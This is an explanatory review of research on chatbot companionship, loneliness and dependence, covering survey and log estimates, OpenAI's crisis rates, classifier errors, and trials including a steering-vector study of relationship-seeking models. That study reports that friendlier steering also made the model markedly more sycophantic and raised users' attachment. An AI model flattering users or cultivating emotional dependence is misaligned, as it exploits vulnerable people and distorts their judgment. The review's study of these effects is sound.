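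The clinicians Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, still propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, partly because they think it could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint, so it offers a way of thinking about cases but doesn't test whether the addiction exists.

Someone who loses sleep to a chatbot and can't stop has a problem, whatever psychiatrists decide to call it. Questions about sleep and control can help to find that person, which is perhaps the best defence of the scales. But a high score isn't a diagnosis, because a questionnaire modelled on addiction will give everyone an addiction score, whether or not the addiction exists. Better evidence would come from people who tried to stop, if someone else confirmed what happened to their work, health and relationships.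 Until there is more such evidence, "problematic use" seems a safer term than "addiction".

### Counting people, weeks or messages

Questionnaires can describe individuals, but journalists usually want to know how many people are affected. The answers vary enormously depending on what is counted. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages a week. Three hundred of them have asked it for emotional support at some time, and 60 do so in a typical week, sending five such messages each. The share is then 30% of people if we count anyone who has ever asked, 6% of people if we count a typical week, and 0.3% if we count messages.

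In a survey, 30% of people would say they had ever sought support. Counting the people who sought it that week would give 6% of the week's users, or 60 people. Those 60 people send 300 messages on the subject, out of 100,000 messages that week, so counting messages would give 0.3%. All three figures are correct, but the largest is 100 times the smallest.

The same thing happens with real data. By mid-2025, most of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories treated the chatbot as a companion at least once a month, but companion turns made up less than a tenth of the average participant's use.

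Weekly figures also don't show whether the same people are counted each week. If 0.15% of users show some sign in any given week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they are different people every week. The yearly share is probably nearer the bottom of that range for emotional dependence, which tends to last, than for a brief crisis.

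### What surveys find

Surveys produce the largest numbers. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

The 33% probably covers everything from a few playful chats to a daily relationship. In most of the countries, young people most often gave their AI companionship a medium rating. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of young people in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led people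 to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains the link.

Estimates of how many people seek emotional support from AI depend on who is surveyed. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* surveyed 584 adults who used generative AI and found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. Distress was the main predictor of seeking support from AI, and people who tend to avoid closeness were less likely to seek it even after controlling for distress.

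These figures are easy to misread. The headline of Gawel's (2026) Healio article on the study, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, rounds 29.3% up and might suggest regular use. The participants were in Israel, and a person counted after using AI for support just once, according to a Hebrew report by Avi Blizovsky (2026). People who never use AI were not in the sample, so the share among all adults must be lower. The 47% is the share of severely distressed AI users who had sought support from AI, not the share of support seekers who were severely distressed.

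Two British figures are further apart, differing more than tenfold. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll by the charity. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support. The share was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, and the research suggests that chatbots were adding to other help rather than replacing it. Much of the gap probably comes from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded, so it would be unwise to quote either figure as the British rate.

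In the charity's poll, 66% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, 27% felt less alone and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. These are people's own judgments, with no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. But a count of people who seek support from AI includes many who are glad they did, so it would be a mistake to treat everyone in it as at risk.

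### What logs find

Logs produce much smaller numbers. In OpenAI's usage study, for example, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The largest categories in the same data were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%), according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites studies by Anthropic and OpenAI to support the view that social interactions are only a small fraction of how people use general assistants.

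Survey results can match the logs if both measure similar things. Zhao and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users what they used AI for most often, and 84.4% answered productivity. Someone who mostly uses ChatGPT to draft emails but sometimes confides in it would give that answer, and would also say yes if asked whether they had ever sought support from it.

Counting chats by topic can miss personal reasoning as well as companionship. If a man asks how to divide his week between his job and his dying mother, a study might classify the chat as practical guidance because he wants a plan. The share of chats classified as relationships and personal reflection can therefore understate how often people discuss their private lives.

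A share of messages also doesn't show how concentrated a use is. The 1.9% could mean that everyone writes about relationships in about one message out of 50, or that about one user in 50 writes about nothing else, which would be far more worrying. To find such people, researchers have to look at heavy users separately. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, combined a survey of roughly 4,000 users with an analysis of conversations in ChatGPT's voice mode and a 28-day trial. Linking a survey to conversations lets researchers see both what people do and how they feel about it.

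People's accounts of their chatbot use can differ sharply from their logs. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of users behaved in a companionship-like way in their conversations, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. People may be embarrassed to report this use, or may not notice it. The measure of companionship-like behaviour may also be too broad, for instance if it counts ordinary friendliness towards a chatbot. Researchers can't settle this from the logs, because the same words may mean much more to one user than to another.

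### OpenAI's crisis rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble. It gives each estimate as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
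| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three user rates can't be added together, because one person may show several signs. Between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users showed at least one.

OpenAI's rate for attachment is far lower than Gallup's 33%, but the two figures are compatible because most companionship use need not involve the kind of dependence OpenAI measured. OpenAI counted only potential signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, among ChatGPT users of every age in a single week. Gallup asked young people whether they had used any AI as a companion.

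Small percentages of a huge user base are still large numbers of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people.

*ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies the same calculation to the other rates, and estimates that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rates are now more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. Multiplying them by today's user numbers would give a false impression of precision.

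### How errors change the head count

A classifier, meaning software that sorts conversations into categories, makes two kinds of mistake when it searches for rare signs. It misses some affected people and flags some unaffected ones. The share of users that it flags is

flagged share = (true share × detection rate) + (unaffected share × false-alarm rate).

Suppose that 0.15% is the share of users flagged for emotional attachment, with no correction for errors. Suppose too that the classifier detects 80% of the people who are really affected and wrongly flags 0.1% of those who aren't. Nearly 800 million users are unaffected, so even that low error rate would produce about 800,000 false alarms. Only 400,000 of the 1.2 million flagged people would really be affected. Since those are 80% of everyone affected, the true total would be about 500,000.

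Changing the assumptions changes the total a great deal.

| False-alarm rate | True total if it detects 80% | True total if it detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 0.01% | 1.4 million | 2.2 million |
| 0.05% | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 0.1% | 0.5 million | 0.8 million |

If the false-alarm rate were 0.15%, false alarms alone could account for every flagged user. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem. It says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

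Heavy users may be especially likely to be counted by mistake. If one flagged message is enough to count a person, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being counted. Someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Counting people this way would make heavy use look more dangerous even if it were harmless.

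Even a classifier that perfectly detected signs of psychosis or suicidal intent could not count the people ChatGPT has harmed. Some users who show these signs were already ill when they opened the app, and some may have got useful help there. The logs have no comparison group, so we can't tell how these people would have fared without a chatbot. A classifier can also miss dependence that users don't mention. Someone might chat happily every evening without ever writing that she has stopped seeing her friends.

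## What randomised trials show about loneliness, attachment and wellbeing

Randomised trials have a comparison group, which chat logs lack. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions of an experience and compare the groups at the end. Random assignment spreads lonely people, busy people and people about to go through a breakup roughly evenly across the groups. If one group ends up lonelier than another by more than chance would explain, the version it got is probably the cause.

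This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned. A trial that assigns people to voice or text can show how voice compares with text, but not how using a chatbot compares with not using one, because everyone had one. It also can't show the effect of chatting for an hour a day if participants chose how long to chat. Trials are also a poor way to study rare, severe harms. At the rate in OpenAI's logs, a trial of 1,000 people would include only one or two with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

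### Voice, text and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 28-day trial from OpenAI's joint project with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine combinations of format and topic. The format was text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. The conversations were either open-ended or based on personal or non-personal prompts. Participants might, for example, ask for help reflecting on what they were grateful for (personal) or ask how historical events shaped modern technology (non-personal). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

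The abstract of the paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. It also reported that personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The current abstract reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. It keeps the finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Anyone who cites this trial to show that voice mode protects people, or that personal conversations make them lonely, is relying on the old version.

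There were good reasons to doubt the early results. The effects were very small, with coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 for loneliness in the two voice groups. The analysis also adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which the format itself had changed. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Comparing a text user and a voice user who both talk for six minutes therefore means comparing someone unusually keen on text with a typical voice user. The adjustment partly undoes the balance that random assignment had created between the groups.

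Most press coverage focused on heavy use. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". In the first version of the paper, people who spent more time with the chatbot finished lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how long each participant used the chatbot, and daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer, and the data would look the same as if the talking had caused the loneliness. Fang warned against concluding that heavier use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

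Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, illustrate the problem with an invented participant, Jonny. He starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot a lot and improves to 22. They argue that the analysis would still link his heavy use to loneliness, because 22 is higher than most people's final score. The example doesn't work very well, because the analysis adjusted for starting scores and so would in effect compare Jonny with other people who began near 32. Most of them would still be near the top of the scale, so his 22 would make heavy use look helpful. The general objection still holds, though, because one questionnaire at the start can't capture whether a person's life is getting better or worse.

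Ophir and colleagues prefer to stress that participants were less lonely on average after the four weeks. That claim is even weaker, because every participant used a chatbot and there was no group without one for comparison. Participants also socialised slightly less by the end, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would need to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to much more. Ophir and colleagues recommend such a trial, and add that four weeks of brief chats can't show that chatbots are safe either.

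### Turning friendliness up and down

Companion apps raise the worry that a model can create attachment by acting like a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning how relationship-seeking a model was. A relationship-seeking model shows emotion, claims experiences of its own and signals that it is invested in the user.

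The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. A third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants. Participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

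The researchers randomised three things for each person: how relationship-seeking the model was, whether the conversations dealt with emotional and personal matters or with UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Because they randomised each one separately, they could estimate its effect while averaging over the other two.

They controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and changes those numbers over many layers of calculation before it produces a reply. The researchers built about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a more reserved one. From these they learned a fixed list of numbers that makes the friendly kind of reply more likely when added partway through the calculation, and less likely when subtracted:

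steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how friendly the model is. At +1 the model talks like an eager friend, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved much like their model at 0.28.

Written instructions can also make a model friendlier, but users can override them by asking for a different style. When the researchers simulated users making such requests, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. Steering therefore kept participants in their randomly assigned condition.

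The vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but people with friendlier models probably also got more agreement. The trial can't separate the effects of friendliness and agreement.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between the pleasure people get from something ("liking") and the drive to go back to it ("wanting"). The two usually rise and fall together, but in dependence a person can feel drawn to something that gives less and less pleasure, as when someone keeps opening a phone game that now bores them.

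The researchers measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, or how strongly people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They then compared the friendly models (λ above zero) with the reserved ones (λ below zero).

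In the first session, people found friendly models 11 points more engaging than reserved ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. It narrowed because people came to find the friendly models slightly less engaging and the reserved ones more so. They never found the friendly models reliably more helpful. Companies that train models on people's reactions to single conversations will therefore tend to overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly manner a month later.

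Attachment, however, was higher with friendly models. Over the month, people who used them scored 6.0 points higher on separation distress and 10.3 points higher on feeling understood. Reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it said, was 2.7 points higher. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over time in every condition, and slightly faster with friendly models, even as people felt less and less understood. People who had used friendly models were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

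As the model became friendlier, attachment and engagement peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, where the model may have seemed to be trying too hard. Current models are closer to λ = 0.5 than to either extreme.

Still, being sad that some chats are over is very different from needing a chatbot to feel all right. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often sorry when a pleasant routine ends. Participants could also stay on at the end to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent did so, and the odds were twice as high as among people who had had only one session. But on average, friendly models got no more goodbyes than reserved ones. This was the only measure of what people did rather than what they said they felt, and it gives weaker support to the idea that friendliness creates attachment.

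### The numbers 23 and 11

Averages can hide people who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependency is forming.

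They express the extra risk as a "number needed to harm", a statistic from medicine that gives how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The reported odds ratios imply that about 25% of people who used friendly models showed the dependency pattern, compared with about 21% of those who used reserved models. With a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, we would expect one more person to show the pattern for roughly every 23 who used a friendly model instead of a reserved one. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones.

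Companionship use usually combines a friendly model with personal conversation. About 27% of people who had both showed the pattern, compared with about 18% of those who debated policy with a reserved model. The difference is 9.1 percentage points, or about one more person in every 11.

"Harm" is the statistic's usual term, but in this trial it means only that someone's ratings of the AI drifted down while their sadness at finishing drifted up, perhaps very slightly. Almost a fifth of the people who discussed policy with a cold AI met this definition, which suggests that it includes many changes unrelated to dependency. The evidence is also stronger for the figure of 11 than for the figures of 23. The researchers used one-sided tests, which test only for an increase, and the result for friendliness (p = 0.025) would have been borderline in an ordinary two-sided test. The combined result (p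 = 0.002) is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Wellbeing, topic and memory

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with reserved models, friendly ones lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month. At the end of the month, friendly models had made no detectable difference to either health score. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect, good or bad, from a month of short conversations.

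The topic did make a tiny difference. People who talked about emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who talked about politics. In a ranking of 100 people by emotional health, a drop that size would move someone in the middle down about two places.

The emotional conversations may not have done even this small amount of harm. Compared with people who had a single session, those who spent a month on emotional topics were no worse off, while those who spent it on politics were slightly better off, by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed out on a benefit they could have had from talking about something else. This comparison is less secure than the others because people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

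The trial can't show whether reasoning is better for people than emotional support, because its emotional group included both comfort and reasoning about personal problems. Participants in that group chose from 25 topics in areas such as health, careers and relationships. One person might have complained about a manager while another worked out whether to resign. In the policy conversations, the model argued in favour of a proposal, and participants had no decision to make about their own lives.

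The results on reliance are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Reliance was 8.6 points higher in the emotional group than in the political group, and the gap grew over the month. But half of the measure asked whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. People who discuss their sleep have more opportunity to do either than people who discuss tax policy, and acting on good advice about sleep is not a sign of a problem. A UK trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, which studied personal advice, comes closer to testing how people use a chatbot to reason about their lives.

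Giving the chatbot memory had little effect on how people felt about it and no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. For half the participants, another model summarised each conversation, noting facts about the person, their preferences and feelings, and any advice given. The chatbot received these summaries in later sessions. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, people gave it 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. It made the AI seem 3.0 points more like a friend than a tool, compared with 14.5 points for relationship-seeking. Friendly models also gave people the impression of being remembered even when the models had no memory.

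In this trial, attachment depended more on how the model behaved and what people talked about than on what the software had stored. That is fairly reassuring for someone who wants to give a chatbot personal context to think something through. But the memory held only summaries of about 20 short chats, and a system with years of conversations and access to someone's email might have a stronger effect. The trial also measured how people felt about the AI, not whether memory made its advice better or worse.

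### A stranger, a journal and word games

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot, so their trial doesn't show whether chatting with one is better than doing something else. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia (UBC) to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

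Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either kind of partner, so the amount they wrote doesn't explain the difference. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

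Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. The researchers stress that they found no sign that chatbots make people lonelier. After the trial, students who had texted a peer were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had chatted with Sam.

Unlike a chatbot, the peers might become the participants' friends, since they were also starting university and the two students could arrange to meet. The trial therefore shows that a new acquaintance helps more than a chatbot. This is useful for a university deciding what to offer its students, but less informative about someone who is housebound and has nobody to text. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

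Trials with older people haven't settled whether Dunn is right. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. Some of these trials may have used robots. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, so the true effect could be a very large reduction, no change or a large increase.

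In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

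People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships. Their scores on the separate social health questionnaire were no different, so they may have been reporting an impression more than a change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that anyone who tries a companion app will get hooked. But these participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which may have kept the relationship shallow.

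### Trials that found benefits

The clearest evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from measurements taken right after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session in which they talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long experiment, talking to a companion consistently reduced loneliness. People also tended to underestimate how much it would help.

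Participants who rate their loneliness before and after chatting with a sympathetic chatbot may guess what the researchers hope to see. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that asked about loneliness only afterwards, and they found the benefit again. To learn why companions helped, they compared an empathetic one with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic bot. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Weizenbaum had noticed that feeling heard mattered to people using ELIZA, a far simpler program.

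Erik Hermann, a marketing professor who did not work on the experiments, says they show that companions can "reliably deliver momentary relief from loneliness" (quoted by Schoenberger). That relief may not last. The UBC students' mood also improved after talking to Sam, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than students who kept a journal.

Flourish, an app built to improve wellbeing, did better over six weeks. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 US undergraduates to the app or a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user is feeling, talks for a few minutes and suggests an activity, such as breathing exercises or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked students with access to use the app at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout.

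By the sixth week, students with the app reported about a third of a standard deviation more positive emotion than the others. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among those with the app, who also gained more in resilience and sense of belonging. The groups did not differ significantly in negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the positive results only narrowly reached statistical significance, and the team tested about 15 outcomes, so one of the positive results could easily be due to chance.

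Cachia and colleagues suspect that the social benefits came partly from what students did away from the app. If so, Flourish is poor evidence for the benefits of AI companionship. A student who compliments a classmate after a prompt from Sunnie, for example, may feel less lonely because of the interaction with the classmate.

Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, treats people who are already ill. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either use Therabot or join a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for another four. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more in Therabot users than in people on the waiting list, at both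 four and eight weeks. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among people who used the chatbot, Therabot. That figure includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. The fair measure of Therabot's effect is how much more its users improved than people on the waiting list.

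Therabot also differed from an ordinary chatbot in its training and supervision. Its makers trained it on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, some of which gave medical advice. Someone who turns to a general assistant for comfort has no clinician watching the conversation, so these results don't transfer to that use.

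### Why the trials give different answers

The trials disagree partly because they compared the chatbot with different alternatives and measured the results at different times. Some of the people who ran the trials also had an interest in the outcome.

| Trial | Comparison | Timing of the main results | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other formats and topics on ChatGPT | After 4 weeks | MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT |
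| Kirk and colleagues | Other versions of the same model | After each session, each week and after 4 weeks | Mainly the UK AI Security Institute and University of Oxford |
| Li and colleagues | A fellow student or a journal | On day 15 | UBC, with University of Pennsylvania researchers who helped build Sam |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Each week for 3 weeks | Princeton University |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A person, videos or nothing | Just after a session, and over a week | Harvard, Bilkent and Pennsylvania researchers; Harvard Business School paid part of the cost |
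| Cachia and colleagues | A waiting list | Over 6 weeks | Flourish Science, which makes the app, with university researchers |
| Heinz and colleagues | A waiting list | After 4 and 8 weeks | Dartmouth, which developed Therabot and funded the trial |

People on a waiting list know they are missing out, while people given a new app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. A waiting list also can't show whether a chatbot works better than some other pleasant daily habit. The trials of Sam and Replika compared the chatbots with daily journaling or word games, and the chatbots reduced loneliness no more than those activities did. Flourish and Therabot might still do better than a journal, but their trials can't show whether they do. Both teams say future research needs an active comparison.

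Purpose-built apps also have different goals from companions. Therabot is designed to reduce symptoms that its users already have when they start. Flourish is designed to get students to do something, often with other people. A companion succeeds if the user enjoys the conversation and comes back. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* likewise treats the evidence on structured therapy chatbots as stronger than that on companions, but as specific to that kind of chatbot. It adds that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users, but have not yet measured them as causal effects across the population.

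Single-session studies measure only whether people feel better straight away. They usually do, and the trials of Sam and of Kirk and colleagues' friendly models found a similar immediate improvement. This is consistent with the lack of lasting benefit, because someone can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely at the end of the month.

The financial interests also deserve some weight. Cachia and Zhao work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board. De Freitas, who also led the loneliness experiments, advises the company and holds shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data declared no conflicts, and the team published its data and analysis code so others can check the work. An interest in the outcome doesn't guarantee a favourable result, since the UBC trial tested a chatbot its own team had designed and found that a stranger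 worked better.

None of these trials assigned anyone to spend hours a day with a companion, and none lasted longer than eight weeks. Studies that follow people for about a year, such as *Living with AI Companions*, allow more time for chatbot use to displace friends, but their participants chose which chatbots to use and how much to use them.

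## What year-long follow-ups of users show

In year-long follow-ups, researchers survey people who already use chatbots, then survey them again months later. Because these people choose how much to chat, a link between chatting and loneliness may arise because loneliness leads people to chat more, as may have happened with the heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

Measuring loneliness at the start lets researchers compare people who began equally lonely but used chatbots differently. But someone could still have become lonely after the first survey, perhaps because a friend moved away, and used chatbots more as a result.

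### A year on Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people chatted, whether people described the chatbots as company, and how freely they confided in them. The intensity score combined daily time with how much people agreed with statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available". To measure wellbeing, the researchers had people rate six statements from 1 to 7, on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

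Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. People with lower wellbeing were more likely to come back, and heavy users were less likely to, so simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. For example, the average rating for "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but it would have fallen even if nobody's life had changed. The researchers adjusted their results for these differences and acknowledge that the adjustment can't remove every bias.

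Use at the start had no detectable direct link to wellbeing a year later, once the analysis took account of starting wellbeing and later use. The negative results came from indirect effects, which multiply two links together. People who chatted one standard deviation more intensively at the start were 0.42 standard deviations higher on intensity a year later. Each standard deviation of later intensity went with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower. The indirect effect is therefore

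0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03.

The table gives results for all three measures in standard deviations of wellbeing. The first two columns of figures follow use from the first survey, and the last two split the link between use and wellbeing at the second survey.

| Measure of use | Early use: direct link | Early use: through later use | Later use: through time with people | Later use: remaining link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
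| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Only the indirect effects, in the two middle columns, were statistically distinguishable from zero, and they were tiny. A difference of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a wellbeing ranking of 100 people by about one place. Wellbeing at the start predicted wellbeing a year later far better, with a coefficient of about 0.75.

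Chatbot use may not have caused even these small effects. The researchers measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the second link could run in reverse, with people who felt low that month chatting more. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating chatbot use between the surveys. The link with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated values moved closer to the first survey. That would happen if only recent use matters, but it would also happen if low mood leads people to chat. The result for companionship also depended on how the researchers measured it. When they used people's own ratings of their companionship use instead of their written descriptions, the indirect effect shrank to −0.01 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

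The researchers also tested whether chatbot use displaced time with people. Those who chatted more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. In the abstract, the researchers conclude that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but their figures don't support the word "mainly". Of the link between intensity of use and wellbeing, −0.02 runs through time with people and −0.06 remains. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link was −0.11, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't distinguish people whose chatbot use had replaced time with others from people who had always spent little time with others.

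About a quarter of the people who returned after a year had stopped using the chatbots. Those who had chatted intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and a year later they used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 who continued, the number whose descriptions of the chatbots pointed to companionship rose from 173 to 217. Narrower categories changed less. For example, the share who described a supportive companion rose from 40.2% to 42.3%.

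### Which comes first?

More frequent surveys make it easier to see what changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months, with four months between surveys. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants in each survey said they had used a chatbot socially.

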